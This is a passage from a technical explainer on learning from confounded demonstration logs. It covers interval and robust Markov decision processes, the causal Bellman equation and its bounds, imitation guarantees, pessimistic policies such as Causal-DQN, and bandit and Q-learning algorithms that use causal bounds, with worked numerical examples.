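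This result is older than its use with confounded data. *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997) introduced decision processes whose rewards and transition probabilities are intervals, partly to merge similar states of a large problem, with the intervals covering the differences between the merged states. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (Dean, Givan and Leach, 2013), a 1997 conference paper later put online, describes the pessimistic model, which has the lowest optimal value at every state, and an algorithm called interval value iteration. The algorithm ranks the states by their current values, picks the least favourable model from this ranking, performs one ordinary update with that model, and repeats. *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision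 processes* (Wu and Koutsoukos, 2008) extended interval value iteration to problems without discounting, such as maximising the chance of ever reaching a goal.

Operations researchers developed a more general theory, called robust Markov decision processes, in which the permitted probabilities can form sets of any shape. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) traces this work back to Satia and Lave in 1973 and credits the more complete theory to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. The condition that lets the probabilities for each state-action pair vary separately is called rectangularity. Existing software, such as *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024), solves the interval case, so a learner with a table of transition bounds does not need a custom solver.

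Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, as Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) note in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*. They prove that dynamic programming, the step-by-step method above, works for all reward functions only if the transition probabilities can vary independently from state to state.

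An assumption that links states can violate this condition. Suppose the learner knows how often "up" succeeds in each context but not the share p of visits with u = 0. The success rate is 0.05 + 0.65p at [0,2] and 0.8 − 0.4p at [4,2]. A larger p raises the value of the plan to reach the red goal and lowers the value of the plan to reach the green one, so no single p is best for both plans. A learner that ignores the link and chooses p separately at each cell still gets valid bounds, but they may be wider than necessary.

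### The causal Bellman equation

For the natural bounds, step 2 has an explicit solution. The unrecorded outcomes of an action have total weight 1 − P(a | s), and the least favourable choice assigns them the lowest reward and the least valuable next state.

In their 2024 paper on eligibility traces, Zhang and Bareinboim call the result the causal Bellman equation. For a learner that takes action a in state s and then follows a policy π, the lower bound is

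Q_low(s, a) = P(a | s) [ E[r | s, a] + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_low(s′) ] + (1 − P(a | s)) [ r_min + γ min V_low ],

with V_low(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q_low(s, a). Here min V_low is the lowest value of any state. The upper bound replaces r_min, min and V_low by r_max, max and V_high. Zhang and Bareinboim state that these bounds are sharp given the log and the Markov property. Li and colleagues adapt the lower bound to the best policy by setting V_low(s) to the largest Q_low(s, a) instead of the average over π.

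(Anyone who implements the equation from either paper should drop the extra sum over next actions. The next state's value does not depend on that index, so a literal reading would multiply the value by the number of actions. Several lines of Zhang and Bareinboim's proofs also print the highest reward where the lower bound needs the lowest.)

The simplest example has one state. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the demonstrator took the learner's action on 70% of visits, and the recorded mean reward was 0.5. With γ = 0.9,

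V_low = 0.7 (0.5 + 0.9 V_low) + 0.3 (0 + 0.9 V_low) = 0.35 + 0.9 V_low,

so V_low = 3.5. The upper bound satisfies V_high = 0.65 + 0.9 V_high, which gives 6.5. The naive value is 5, and the full range of possible values is 0 to 10.

In the running example, the learner knows more than the equation assumes, namely that "up" from [0,2] leads either up or down and how every other move on its route works. The success rate of "up" is then at its lower bound of 0.102 in the worst model and at 0.882 in the best. The plan of trying "up" until it works and then entering the red goal is worth between −3.3 and 7.6. With the recalculated bounds for [4,2], the corresponding plan for the green goal is worth between 1.0 and 3.1. The true values are −0.4 for red and 2.6 for green. The intervals leave the naive model's ranking of red above green far from certain, but they do not rule it out.

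A learner that knows the reward for each next state should minimise the sum r + γV instead of each part separately. Suppose an unrecorded outcome could take the robot either to an ordinary cell, with a reward of −1 and a later value of 4, or into a goal, with a reward of 10 and a later value of 0. With γ = 0.9, the ordinary cell is worth −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6 and the goal is worth 10, so the correct worst case is 2.6. The equation as printed combines the worst reward with the worst next value and gives −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, which is lower than the value of either outcome.

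### Why intervals widen when states differ in value

For a policy that takes action a in state s, subtracting the lower bound from the upper one gives

width(s) = P(a | s) γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) width(s′) + (1 − P(a | s)) [ r_max − r_min + γ (max V_high − min V_low) ].

When the log contains the learner's action, only the uncertainty about the next state's value contributes to the width of the bounds. Otherwise, the learner could move to any state, so the gap between the best state's upper bound and the worst state's lower bound contributes to the width. This gap equals the width in the one-state example and is larger when some states are better than others.

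Splitting the single state into a good one and a poor one shows the effect. In both, the demonstrator takes the learner's action on 70% of visits, and on those visits the agent stays in the same state. The recorded mean reward is 0.8 in the good state and 0.2 in the poor one.

| State | Naive value | Bounds if the learner knows that it will stay put | Bounds from the log alone |
|---|---|---|---|
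| Good | 8 | 5.6 to 8.6 | 2.5 to 8.6 |
| Poor | 2 | 1.4 to 4.4 | 1.4 to 7.5 |

The propensity and the reward range are the same as before, but the width has roughly doubled, from 3 to 6.1. In the worst model, the action moves the learner from the good state to the poor one 30% of the time, and the learner never gets out. In the best model, the action moves the learner out of the poor state 30% of the time. We could prove that the good state is better if we knew the transitions, but we can't from the log alone because the intervals overlap.

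The bounds on long-run value become less informative as the discount factor γ grows and later rewards count for more. The intervals from the log cover 40% of the possible range of values at γ = 0.5, 61% at γ = 0.9, and 71% at γ = 0.99. If the transitions were known, the intervals would cover 30% at any discount factor.

These intervals are still much narrower than those for a context that lasts a whole episode, which covered 97% of the range after ten steps at the same 70% rate of agreement. With one-step contexts, if a logged action differs from the learner's plan, only the data from that step is unusable, and the log is useful again from the next state. In the one-state example, the interval covers 30% of the range regardless of the number of steps.

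### A missing constraint in Zhang and Zavlanos's algorithm

After bounding the value of each state, Zhang and Zavlanos use a separate procedure, Algorithm 3, to convert these bounds into bounds on action values. For the upper bound, the procedure ranks the possible next states by value and, starting with the best, gives each its highest permitted probability until the probabilities sum to one. It does not check the lower bounds on these probabilities.

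Suppose an action can lead to three states with values 10, 5 and 0, and the joint frequencies of the action and these states are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The propensity is 0.4, so the upper bounds on the transition probabilities are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8.

| Value of next state | Joint frequency | Upper bound | Probability in Algorithm 3 | Probability in the best permitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
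| 5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Expected next value | | | 8.5 | 7.5 |

Algorithm 3 gives the worst state a probability of zero, although the action led there on 20% of all recorded visits. The same omission reduces the lower bound from 1.5 to 1.0. The bounds are still valid because the algorithm covers every permitted model, but it also covers some impossible ones, so the interval is 7.5 wide when it should be 6.

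The fix is to give every next state its joint frequency first and then assign all the remaining probability to the best or worst state, as the causal Bellman equation does. Omitting the lower bounds does no harm when there are only two possible next states, since an upper bound on one probability implies a lower bound on the other. The grid experiment is unaffected because "up" has only two outcomes at [0,2] and [4,2]. The nested optimisation includes the lower bounds, so the loss occurs only in the conversion to action values.

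The printed algorithm also defines a single list of next-state values and uses it for both ends of the interval. An implementation needs two lists, one of V_high values for the upper end and one of V_low values for the lower end, because otherwise one end can be invalid.

### The windy gridworld

Zhang and Bareinboim test their equation on a three-by-three grid. The agent starts in the top-left cell and tries to reach the middle cell of the bottom row. It can move in four directions or stay put, and every step costs 1. At each step, the wind pushes the agent one further cell north, south, east or west with probability 0.1 each, and there is no wind with probability 0.6. If a move would take the agent off the grid, it stops at the edge. The wind is the hidden context, and because it is drawn anew at every step, it fits the theory exactly.

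The demonstrator senses the wind. In the top-left cell, it moves down in still air or when the wind blows east or west, and moves right when the wind blows north or south. The learner wants to evaluate a fixed policy that heads for the goal regardless of the wind. The probabilities below, calculated from this description, are for moving down from the top-left cell.

| Next cell | True probability | Naive estimate | Natural bounds |
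|---|---|---|---|
| One cell down | 0.7 | 0.875 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Centre | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Bottom left | 0.1 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |
| No movement | 0.1 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |

In the log, moving down never carries the agent two cells down or leaves it in place, because the demonstrator avoids the move in exactly the winds that would cause those outcomes. Three standard methods for evaluating a policy from another agent's data gave incorrect values, but the bounds from the causal Bellman equation contained the true values.

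Zhang and Bareinboim also computed the bounds directly from 50,000 recorded samples, without first estimating a model. For each record, their algorithm weights the recorded reward and next state by π(a | s), the probability that the learner's policy would have taken the recorded action, and gives the remaining weight to the worst or best case. It doesn't need to estimate the demonstrator's propensities separately, because each action already appears in the log as often as the demonstrator took it. The "eligibility traces" in the paper's title are a standard device that passes each correction back to the states visited earlier in the episode. A second algorithm bounds action values in the same way. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that both algorithms converge to the bounds, and in the experiment the estimates matched the closed-form results.

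In another experiment, the demonstrator ignored the wind and always moved to the middle column before going down. Nothing was confounded, so the only problem was that in some cells the demonstrator never took the learner's action. The standard methods failed again because they had no data on those actions. The bounds still held, because when the propensity is zero the equation uses only the worst or best case.

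These tests show that the algorithms work as intended, but they give less evidence of how useful the bounds are. With fresh wind at every step, the theorem already guarantees that the exact bounds contain the true values. The equation also allows transitions that the wind could not produce. For the 20% of visits to the top-left cell on which the demonstrator did not move down, the upper bound is computed as if moving down would have led to the goal, the best cell on the grid, even though the goal is three cells away and a move with a gust covers at most two. A learner that knows the map can restrict the best and worst cases to the four cells in the table, which can only tighten the interval.

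Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, is the published version of this work.

### Why value bounds still cannot rank two actions

The natural bounds on immediate rewards never show that one action is better than another at the same state. The bounds on long-run value also cannot show this if both actions have the same reward range and the learner cannot rule out any next state for either of them. This holds even though a good action also leads to better states.

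To prove this for actions a and b, we build a model that fits the log and in which b is at least as good as a. Let V be the value of each state in this model, and write

low = r_min + γ min V  and  high = r_max + γ max V.

These are the worst and best results that any single step could have. In the model, every unrecorded outcome of a has the result "low" and every unrecorded outcome of b has the result "high". The recorded outcomes of both actions lie somewhere between the two. Therefore

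Q(s, a) ≤ P(a | s) high + (1 − P(a | s)) low = low + P(a | s) (high − low)

and

Q(s, b) ≥ P(b | s) low + (1 − P(b | s)) high = low + (1 − P(b | s)) (high − low).

The demonstrator takes only one action per visit, so P(a | s) is at most 1 − P(b | s), and Q(s, a) ≤ Q(s, b).

V and the model are defined in terms of each other, so we start from any guess for V and repeatedly update the model and the values. Each pass again shrinks the error by the factor γ, so the process converges to a consistent pair. This holds whether the learner later follows a fixed policy or the best one.

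The lower bound for a is at most Q(s, a) in this model, and the upper bound for b is at least Q(s, b), so the lower bound for a can never exceed the upper bound for b. Exchanging a and b gives a model with the opposite order, so the order of the two action values is not the same in every model. This is a stronger result than overlapping intervals, because two action values can have overlapping intervals and still keep the same order in every model when both depend on the values of the same later states.

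The same reasoning applies to whole policies. For any two deterministic policies, we can assign the worst unrecorded outcomes to the first policy's action and the best to the second's at every state where they differ, judged by the first policy's values. Switching to the second policy's action is then no worse at any state, so by the standard policy improvement theorem, the second policy is at least as good as the first from every starting state. Proving one deterministic policy better than another therefore requires information beyond the log, such as a map that limits where each action can lead.

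## What can be guaranteed from demonstrations alone

A learner that cannot experiment must choose a policy using only the log, which is not enough to prove that one deterministic policy is better than another. If the hidden context affects both rewards and transitions, the learner has no policy that is certain to do at least as well as the demonstrator. It can always find the policy with the highest guaranteed return, but that return may be low, and the policy tends to repeat whatever the demonstrator did most often.

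### No policy is certain to match the demonstrator

Bareinboim and colleagues count imitation as successful if the learner's expected return is at least the demonstrator's. Ruan and colleagues prove that the log cannot guarantee this when a one-step context affects both rewards and transitions. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and assume that in every state the demonstrator sometimes takes each action and sometimes earns a reward from it. Under these assumptions, there is a model that fits the log in which every context-free policy has a lower expected return than the demonstrator from every starting state.

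For a single decision, the proof takes a few lines. Choose the model in which each action would have earned nothing whenever the demonstrator avoided it. Every expected reward is then at its natural lower bound, P(a | s) E[r | s, a], so a learner with policy π earns

Σₐ π(a | s) P(a | s) E[r | s, a],

while the demonstrator earns

Σₐ P(a | s) E[r | s, a].

The sums differ only in the factor π(a | s), which can equal 1 for at most one action. The learner therefore earns less reward whenever the demonstrator has earned reward with two different actions.

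In the earlier example of two slot machines, the demonstrator's overall success rate was 0.24. In the worst model consistent with the log, the left machine pays out at a rate of 0.03 and the right at 0.21, so no learner can exceed 0.21. The true rates are 0.66 and 0.36, so playing either machine every time would give a higher success rate than the demonstrator's. The learner may well do better than the demonstrator, but the log cannot guarantee it.

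For longer problems, let V_D(s) be the demonstrator's own expected return from s, which can be computed from the log. We choose the model in which every unrecorded outcome earns nothing and leads to the state where V_D is lowest. Suppose the learner takes one action and then hands control back to the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would have taken the same action, nothing changes. Otherwise the learner gets the worst possible result, so on average this one step lowers the return below V_D(s). Each further step the learner takes can only lower it more. Ruan and colleagues use the same construction but work backwards from a final step.

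A simple example is a bandit whose hidden context is a fair coin. The reward is 1 if the action and the coin differ and 0 if they match. The demonstrator sees the coin, always picks the opposite, and earns 1 every time. A learner that copies how often the demonstrator picks each action will pick each one half the time and earn 0.5 on average, as does every other policy that ignores the coin. The natural bounds on each action's expected reward are 0.5 and 1. Both actions have an expected reward of 0.5 in this bandit, so it is the worst model consistent with its log. A bandit in which both actions always give a reward of 1 would produce the same log, but any learner would match the demonstrator's reward in it.

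Ruan and colleagues also tested imitation on 1,000 random models with two states, two actions and two reward levels. Every imitator earned less than the demonstrator, and the shortfall was rarely as small as about 0.5. They print the frequencies for one model, where their own algorithm fell short by 1.9019. If we assume a discount factor of 0.9 and solve for the worst case under those frequencies, the demonstrator earns 4.06 and the best learner 2.16, a shortfall of 1.90. The match suggests they scored the learners in the worst model compatible with each log. The test therefore confirms the construction, but it doesn't show how often imitation fails in ordinary environments.

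### When copying is enough

Copying the demonstrator works if the learner sees enough of what the demonstrator saw. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an exact condition for a single decision with a known causal graph and an unrecorded reward. The variables the learner sees must block every path between action and reward, except those that carry the action's own effects.

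In one example, a drone filming a highway records the speeds and positions of cars, but not the tail lights of the car ahead, which the driver is watching. In a simplified version, the driver earns a reward of 1, while a perfect copy of the recorded behaviour earns 0.5. If the lights influenced the driver but had no direct effect on the reward, a perfect copy would earn as much as the driver.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) extends this approach to long tasks. Its learners sometimes outperformed the expert, while methods that ignored the causal structure learned nothing useful. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proposes inferring part of the context from earlier steps, which is possible when the context persists.

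### Two algorithms for partial confounding

Ruan and colleagues then consider a context that affects only the rewards or only the transitions. Their learner has less information than the one in the transfer problem because its log omits the rewards. Instead, the learner has only a family of candidate reward functions, one of which matches the demonstrator's average rewards E[r | s, a].

Both of their algorithms modify generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL trains a discriminator to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's, and trains a policy to produce pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's.

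If the context affects only the rewards, the log reveals where each action leads, so the learner can simulate any policy. But an action's guaranteed reward is only P(a | s) times its recorded average. The algorithm CAIL-R allows for this as follows:

1. Take a batch of the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the log.
2. Simulate the current policy to produce a batch of the learner's pairs.
3. Update the discriminator, giving each of the learner's pairs the weight P(a | s).
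4. Update the policy against the discriminator with the same weights, and return to step 1.

If the context affects only the transitions, the rewards need no such discount, but the learner no longer knows where its actions lead. CAIL-T therefore changes the simulation:

1. Estimate the value of each state under the current policy.
2. Give each next state its joint frequency with the action, and give all the remaining probability to the least valuable state.
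3. Simulate the policy with these worst-case transitions.
4. Update the discriminator and the policy as in GAIL, and return to step 1.

CAIL-R was tested on a driving task in which the recorded state includes the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. The hidden context, such as a slippery road, affects a reward for safety, comfort and efficiency. Over 100 trajectories, CAIL-R earned a higher average reward than both GAIL and behavioural cloning, which fits the demonstrator's action frequencies directly.

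CAIL-T was tested on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. The state describes the patient's health, such as whether the heart rate has long been high, and the action is whether to give a medicine. Hidden factors might include the patient's socioeconomic status or the caregiver's experience. CAIL-T achieved the highest return, and the standard methods did not match the doctors.

Ruan and colleagues present both results only as charts. The medical result also depends on their simulation, because patient records cannot show what would have happened under treatments that nobody gave.

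### What the guarantee requires

CAIL-R comes with a guarantee that its policy matches the demonstrator, but only if a quantity called the worst-case gap is at most zero. Let ρ(s) be the expected number of visits to s under the demonstrator, with later visits discounted, and let ρ_π(s) be the same number under the learner's policy. The gap is

min over π, max over r:  Σ r(s, a) P(a | s) [ ρ(s) − π(a | s) ρ_π(s) ],

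where the sum runs over states and actions, and r ranges over the candidate reward functions.

With only one state, both visit counts equal 1 / (1 − γ), and for any candidate r the sum becomes

Σₐ r(a) P(a) (1 − π(a)) / (1 − γ).

No term is negative, and a term is zero only if the action earns no reward, the demonstrator never takes it, or the learner always takes it. So if the demonstrator earns rewards with two or more actions, the gap is positive for every policy. In the coin example with γ = 0.9, the demonstrator earns 10 in total and the learner is guaranteed only 5. The algorithm still returns a policy, but the theorem gives no guarantee about it.

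With several states, the gap can be zero or negative, but only if the learner already knows something about the reward. If the candidate reward functions include one that equals 1 for every action in every state, the gap is positive unless the demonstrator always took the same action in each state the learner visits.

Knowing the reward can help the learner, as in an additional experiment by Ruan and colleagues where nearly all the reward comes from one action in one of two states. If that reward function is the only candidate and γ = 0.9, the demonstrator's return calculated from the published frequencies is 2.63, and the best learner is guaranteed 2.81. The learner loses almost nothing in the rewarding state, because the other action earned almost nothing there. In the other state, the learner always takes one action, which leads back to the rewarding state 68% of the time, compared with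 58% for the demonstrator's mixture of actions.

CAIL-T has a similar condition. With one state, copying the demonstrator's proportions makes the gap exactly zero, because rewards are unconfounded and there is nowhere else to go. With several states, the condition generally fails if the reward depends only on the current state, such as a robot's position or a patient's health. A better choice of action then brings no immediate reward to make up for the worst-case transitions, so the impossibility argument applies again. (The exceptions are cases where the demonstrator never varies its actions or its choices make no difference to later value.)

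*Towards Safe Policy Learning Under Partial Identifiability* (Joshi, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2024) instead aims for a policy that does at least as well as the one currently in use. If the current policy does not rely on the hidden context, the learner can always meet this target by keeping it.

### Maximising the lower bound

In each state, a pessimistic policy takes the action with the highest lower bound Q_low(s, a) from the causal Bellman equation. Its true return is at least V_low, because V_low is its return in the worst model that fits the log. This guarantee requires no assumption about the demonstrator's skill.

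On the grid, the lower bounds are −3.3 for the red plan and 1.0 for the green plan, so a pessimistic learner correctly chooses the green plan.

However, this choice depends on how often the demonstrator tried "up" on the way to green. If the pessimistic learner used the published interval for [4,2] instead of the recalculated one, the guaranteed value of the green plan would be −4.4, and the learner would choose red.

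### Causal-DQN

Li and colleagues apply the same idea to video games in Causal-DQN, the algorithm that scored 21.0 in masked Pong. An ordinary deep Q-network uses each record to update only the action that the demonstrator took. Causal-DQN uses it to update every action available in that state:

- For the action taken, the target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), as usual, where s′ is the recorded next state.
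- For every other action, the target is r_min + γ min max Q(s″, a′), where the minimum runs over possible next states s″.

Training with squared error averages these targets in proportion to how often the demonstrator took each action, which reproduces the weights in the causal Bellman equation. To approximate the worst next state, the algorithm draws states at random and keeps the lowest value. This sample can miss the true worst state, so the network's estimates are not strict lower bounds.

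Li and colleagues tested Causal-DQN on twelve Atari games with part of the screen masked. The table shows average scores for six of them after a million steps.

| Game | What the mask hides | Demonstrator | Ordinary DQN on the same kind of data | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Right half of the ring, score, time | 89.0 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | Score, lives | 219.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
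| ChopperCommand | Radar map, score, lives | 1,280 | 1,076 | 1,658 |
| Gopher | The gopher's tunnel, score | 5,481 | 752 | 7,327 |
| KungFuMaster | Score, lives | 35,400 | 13,674 | 44,196 |
| Seaquest | Score, lives | 1,412 | 282 | 980 |

On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 over the twelve games and the ordinary network averaged 0.10. Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games. In Gopher, for example, the demonstrator follows the gopher as it moves underground, while Causal-DQN waits near the centre until the gopher digs its way out, which works better. These results do not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the real games are not the worst models that fit the recordings.

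With a stronger demonstrator, the average fell to 0.55, although the raw scores rose in seven games. Causal-DQN scored −16.9 in Boxing because this demonstrator fights in the half of the ring that the mask hides. When Li and colleagues masked the other half, Causal-DQN reached the maximum score of 100. In Asterix, it scored 586, while the demonstrator scored 250,182. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator often varies between several good actions in this game, which a deterministic learner cannot reproduce.

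Causal-DQN's large advantage over ordinary DQN may not come mainly from handling confounding. In six of the twelve games, the mask hides only the score and remaining lives, which should have little effect on which action is best. Yet ordinary DQN still failed in Breakout. It has little data on actions the demonstrator avoids, so it can easily overrate them even when nothing is hidden. Causal-DQN gives such actions low values in either case. Li and colleagues do not compare Causal-DQN with behavioural cloning or another pessimistic method, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

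The learner also gets some experimental data, because the detailed version of the algorithm sometimes replaces the demonstrator's choice with a random action. A log of demonstrations alone would not contain such data.

### Frequent actions are not always the best

For a single decision, the pessimistic learner ranks actions by

r_min + P(a | s) (E[r | s, a] − r_min).

If two actions have the same recorded average, it picks the one the demonstrator took more often. It can also pick an action with a lower average if the demonstrator took that action often enough, which can be a poor choice even when the demonstrator is perfect.

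Suppose there are two contexts, a common one (70% of visits) and a rare one (30%). Action A earns 0.6 in the common context and 0 in the rare one, while action B earns 0.5 and 1, respectively. The demonstrator always picks the better action, so it takes A in the common context and B in the rare one.

| | Propensity | Recorded average | Natural bounds | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 to 0.72 | 0.42 |
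| Action B | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 to 1.00 | 0.65 |

The pessimistic learner picks A because A guarantees 0.42 and B guarantees only 0.30. It earns 0.42, although B would have earned 0.65. The learner needs the action that is best on average, but the demonstrator's choices only show which action is best most often.

The ranking also depends on r_min, which we may not be able to determine from the log. Suppose the demonstrator took one action on 40% of visits and earned 0.9 on average, and took another on 60% and earned 0.5. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the lower bounds are 0.36 and 0.30, so the learner picks the first action. If it is −1, even if no such loss appears in the log, the bounds are −0.24 and −0.10, so the learner picks the second. If r_min is low enough, the learner always picks the demonstrator's most frequent action, whatever the recorded rewards.

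### Whether to accept pessimism

Pessimism is easiest to justify when a bad result is irreversible. A hospital may prefer a treatment with a known minimum success rate to one that could be better or much worse. A competent demonstrator may also avoid an action because of dangers the log does not record, and a pessimistic learner will usually avoid it too.

Economists call this rule maximin, and many dislike it. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) repeats the criticism that it is unreasonably pessimistic. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that in a broad class of problems, a rule that ignores all the data is optimal under maximin. Something similar would happen with the slot machines if the learner had to fix its rule before seeing the log. In the worst possible world neither machine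 ever pays, so every rule does equally badly. The pessimistic learner avoids this problem by considering only worlds that fit the log.

The main alternative is minimax regret, which picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what the best action would have earned and what the chosen action earns. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) compares the two rules for a choice between two treatments. In the example above, the largest possible regret is 1.00 − 0.42 = 0.58 for A and 0.72 − 0.30 = 0.42 for B, so minimax regret picks B, which is the correct choice.

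If the decision applies to many patients or robots, Manski recommends dividing them between the options. If 58% get B and 42% get A, the largest possible regret is 0.24 per case, compared with 0.42 if all of them get B.

Minimax regret can also choose wrongly. For two actions with the same reward range, it amounts to assuming that every unrecorded outcome had a reward halfway between the lowest and the highest. The log contains no more evidence for that assumption than for the pessimistic one. In the earlier example from Liu and colleagues, both rules pick the worse action, although it is worse by only 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 11. Minimax regret is also harder to apply over many steps, because the learner has to compare its policy with the best policy in each possible model rather than work with one worst model, as the causal Bellman equation does.

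Any rule that allows for confounding can do harm when there is no confounding. *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (Cui, 2021) gives an example with no hidden confounding in which a treatment raises the success rate by 20 percentage points in each of two groups. An ordinary analysis recommends the treatment for everyone, but an analyst who uses an instrument to compute bounds for each group and then minimises the largest regret withholds it from one group.

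Cui suggests starting with the ordinary analysis and changing a decision only where the bounds show that it is wrong. The natural bounds cannot prove that one action is better than another when both have the same range of possible rewards, so a learner that followed this advice would always keep the naive choice between them and, on the grid, would still choose red.

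## Using the bounds when the learner can experiment

A learner cannot tell from the log which of two actions is better, but it can try both if it can act in the environment. Trials take time and reduce the reward earned, so the bounds are useful if they reduce the number of trials needed. Bareinboim and colleagues call this setting causal offline-to-online learning. The learner first learns what it can from the demonstrator's records and then improves its policy by experiment.

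### Capping optimistic estimates

In the earlier example of two slot machines, the left machine pays at a rate of 0.66, which the log bounds between 0.03 and 0.73. The right machine pays at a rate of 0.36, which the log bounds between 0.21 and 0.51. The learner loses an average of 0.30 each time it plays the right machine instead of the left, and the sum of these losses is the learner's cumulative regret.

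Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms keep regret low through optimism. The learner computes an index for each machine, which is the highest success rate that is still plausible given that machine's own results, and plays the machine with the highest index. A machine with few plays has a high index, so the learner tries it, and the index falls if the results are poor.

Zhang and Bareinboim start from a version called kl-UCB. After N plays with an average payoff of m, the index is the largest μ that satisfies

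N × KL(m, μ) ≤ ln t + 3 ln ln t,

where t is the total number of plays so far. The function KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how easily data can distinguish two success rates. Their algorithm, B-kl-UCB, adds the causal bounds in two places:

1. Discard any machine whose upper bound is below another machine's lower bound.
2. Play each remaining machine once.
3. Before each further play, compute every index, lower it to the machine's upper bound if it is higher, and play the machine with the highest result.

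In the example, the right machine's index cannot exceed 0.51. The left machine's index starts high and settles towards 0.66. The learner therefore returns to the right machine only if an unlucky run pushes the left machine's index below 0.51.

Their regret theorem has three cases for an inferior machine with true rate μₓ and upper bound hₓ. Let μ* be the best machine's true rate.

| Position of the upper bound hₓ | Expected plays of the inferior machine in T plays |
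|---|---|
| Below another machine's lower bound | 0 |
| Otherwise, below μ* | At most 4 + 4e ln ln T |
| At or above μ* | About ln T / KL(μₓ, μ*), as without bounds |

The example falls into the second case because 0.51 is below 0.66. For 5,000 plays, the formulas give at most 27 plays of the right machine with the cap and about 46 without it. For a million plays, they give 33 and 74.

Zhang and Bareinboim simulated 5,000 plays and averaged the regret over 200 repetitions. They also tested Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate for each machine and plays the machine with the highest draw. Their capped version redraws each machine's rate until it lies inside that machine's causal interval.

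| Algorithm | No log | Log used as causal bounds | Log used naively |
|---|---|---|---|
| kl-UCB | 17.97 | 0.47 | 1,499.70 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.14 | 1.14 | 1,499.99 |

A regret of 0.47 means fewer than two plays of the right-hand machine, one of which is the required first play. The naive learners treated the logged averages as if they were the effects of the actions. They lost about 0.30 on every play, which means they almost never used the better machine.

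### Good demonstrators give weak caps

This large saving depends on the demonstrator always picking the worse machine for the context, which is unusual. A short calculation shows that the second case cannot occur if the demonstrator does at least as well as the best fixed action.

Let D be the demonstrator's average reward. Action a contributes P(a) E[r | a] to D, and the other actions contribute at most (1 − P(a)) r_max. The sum of these two expressions is the natural upper bound for a, so no action's upper bound is below D. If D is at least μ*, every upper bound is at least μ*, which is the third case.

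In the example, D is only 0.24 and μ* is 0.66. In the earlier two-action example from Liu and colleagues, the expert earns 6.85 and the best fixed action earns 6.5. The upper bounds there are 10.5 and 7.35, and neither improves the long-run guarantee.

The upper bound can also be unhelpful when the demonstrator performs poorly. In another example from Zhang and Bareinboim's appendix, the demonstrator's reward is 0.22 and the better machine's is 0.52, but the other machine's upper bound is 0.58, too high to rule that machine out. They prove that in such cases no algorithm that performs reasonably on every bandit problem can improve on the logarithmic rate.

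The cap may still save some early plays, although it did not in one test with a different kind of source data. In that test, both options had an upper bound of 0.61, and the better one had an average reward of 0.4. Regret was 23.70 with the cap and 22.51 without it.

As shown earlier, natural bounds never allow the learner to discard an action in step 1, but bounds from data with an instrument can. In Zhang and Bareinboim's test with an instrument, the intervals for the two options were 0.48 to 0.61 and 0.70 to 0.83, so the learner discarded the worse option immediately. It had no regret, compared with 25.94 for ordinary kl-UCB.

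### Two ways to use bounds in Q-learning

Zhang and Zavlanos extend the idea to sequences of actions. They first compute an interval from Q_low(s, a) to Q_high(s, a) for the long-run value of each action. Their first algorithm then modifies ordinary Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Π[ (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′)) ]

The learning rate α determines how much weight the latest trial receives. The projection Π leaves a result inside the interval unchanged and moves any other result to the nearer end. For example, the plan for the green goal is worth between 1.0 and 3.1, so if a learner starts with an estimate of zero, the first update moves it to at least 1.0.

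The second algorithm uses only the upper bounds. It maintains an optimistic estimate Q_U and always takes the action with the highest one:

Q_U(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_U(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q_U(s′, a′) + b)
Q_U(s, a) ← min( Q_U(s, a), Q_high(s, a) )

The bonus b shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state. Without the second line, this is UCB-Q learning, a standard algorithm. The cap prevents the learner from exploring an action based on an estimated return that the bounds rule out.

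The finding about good demonstrators also holds for this algorithm when contexts last one step and the bounds come only from the log. For visits where the demonstrator took another action, Q_high is computed with the best possible reward and next state, which are at least as good as what the demonstrator obtained. Repeating this argument at each step shows that Q_high(s, a) is at least the demonstrator's own return from s. If the demonstrator acts optimally for each context, this return is at least the best that a context-free learner can achieve, so no action's cap is low enough for the learner to rule that action out without trying it. Extra information, such as a map of the grid, can lower the caps further.

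### Why valid bounds do not change the limit

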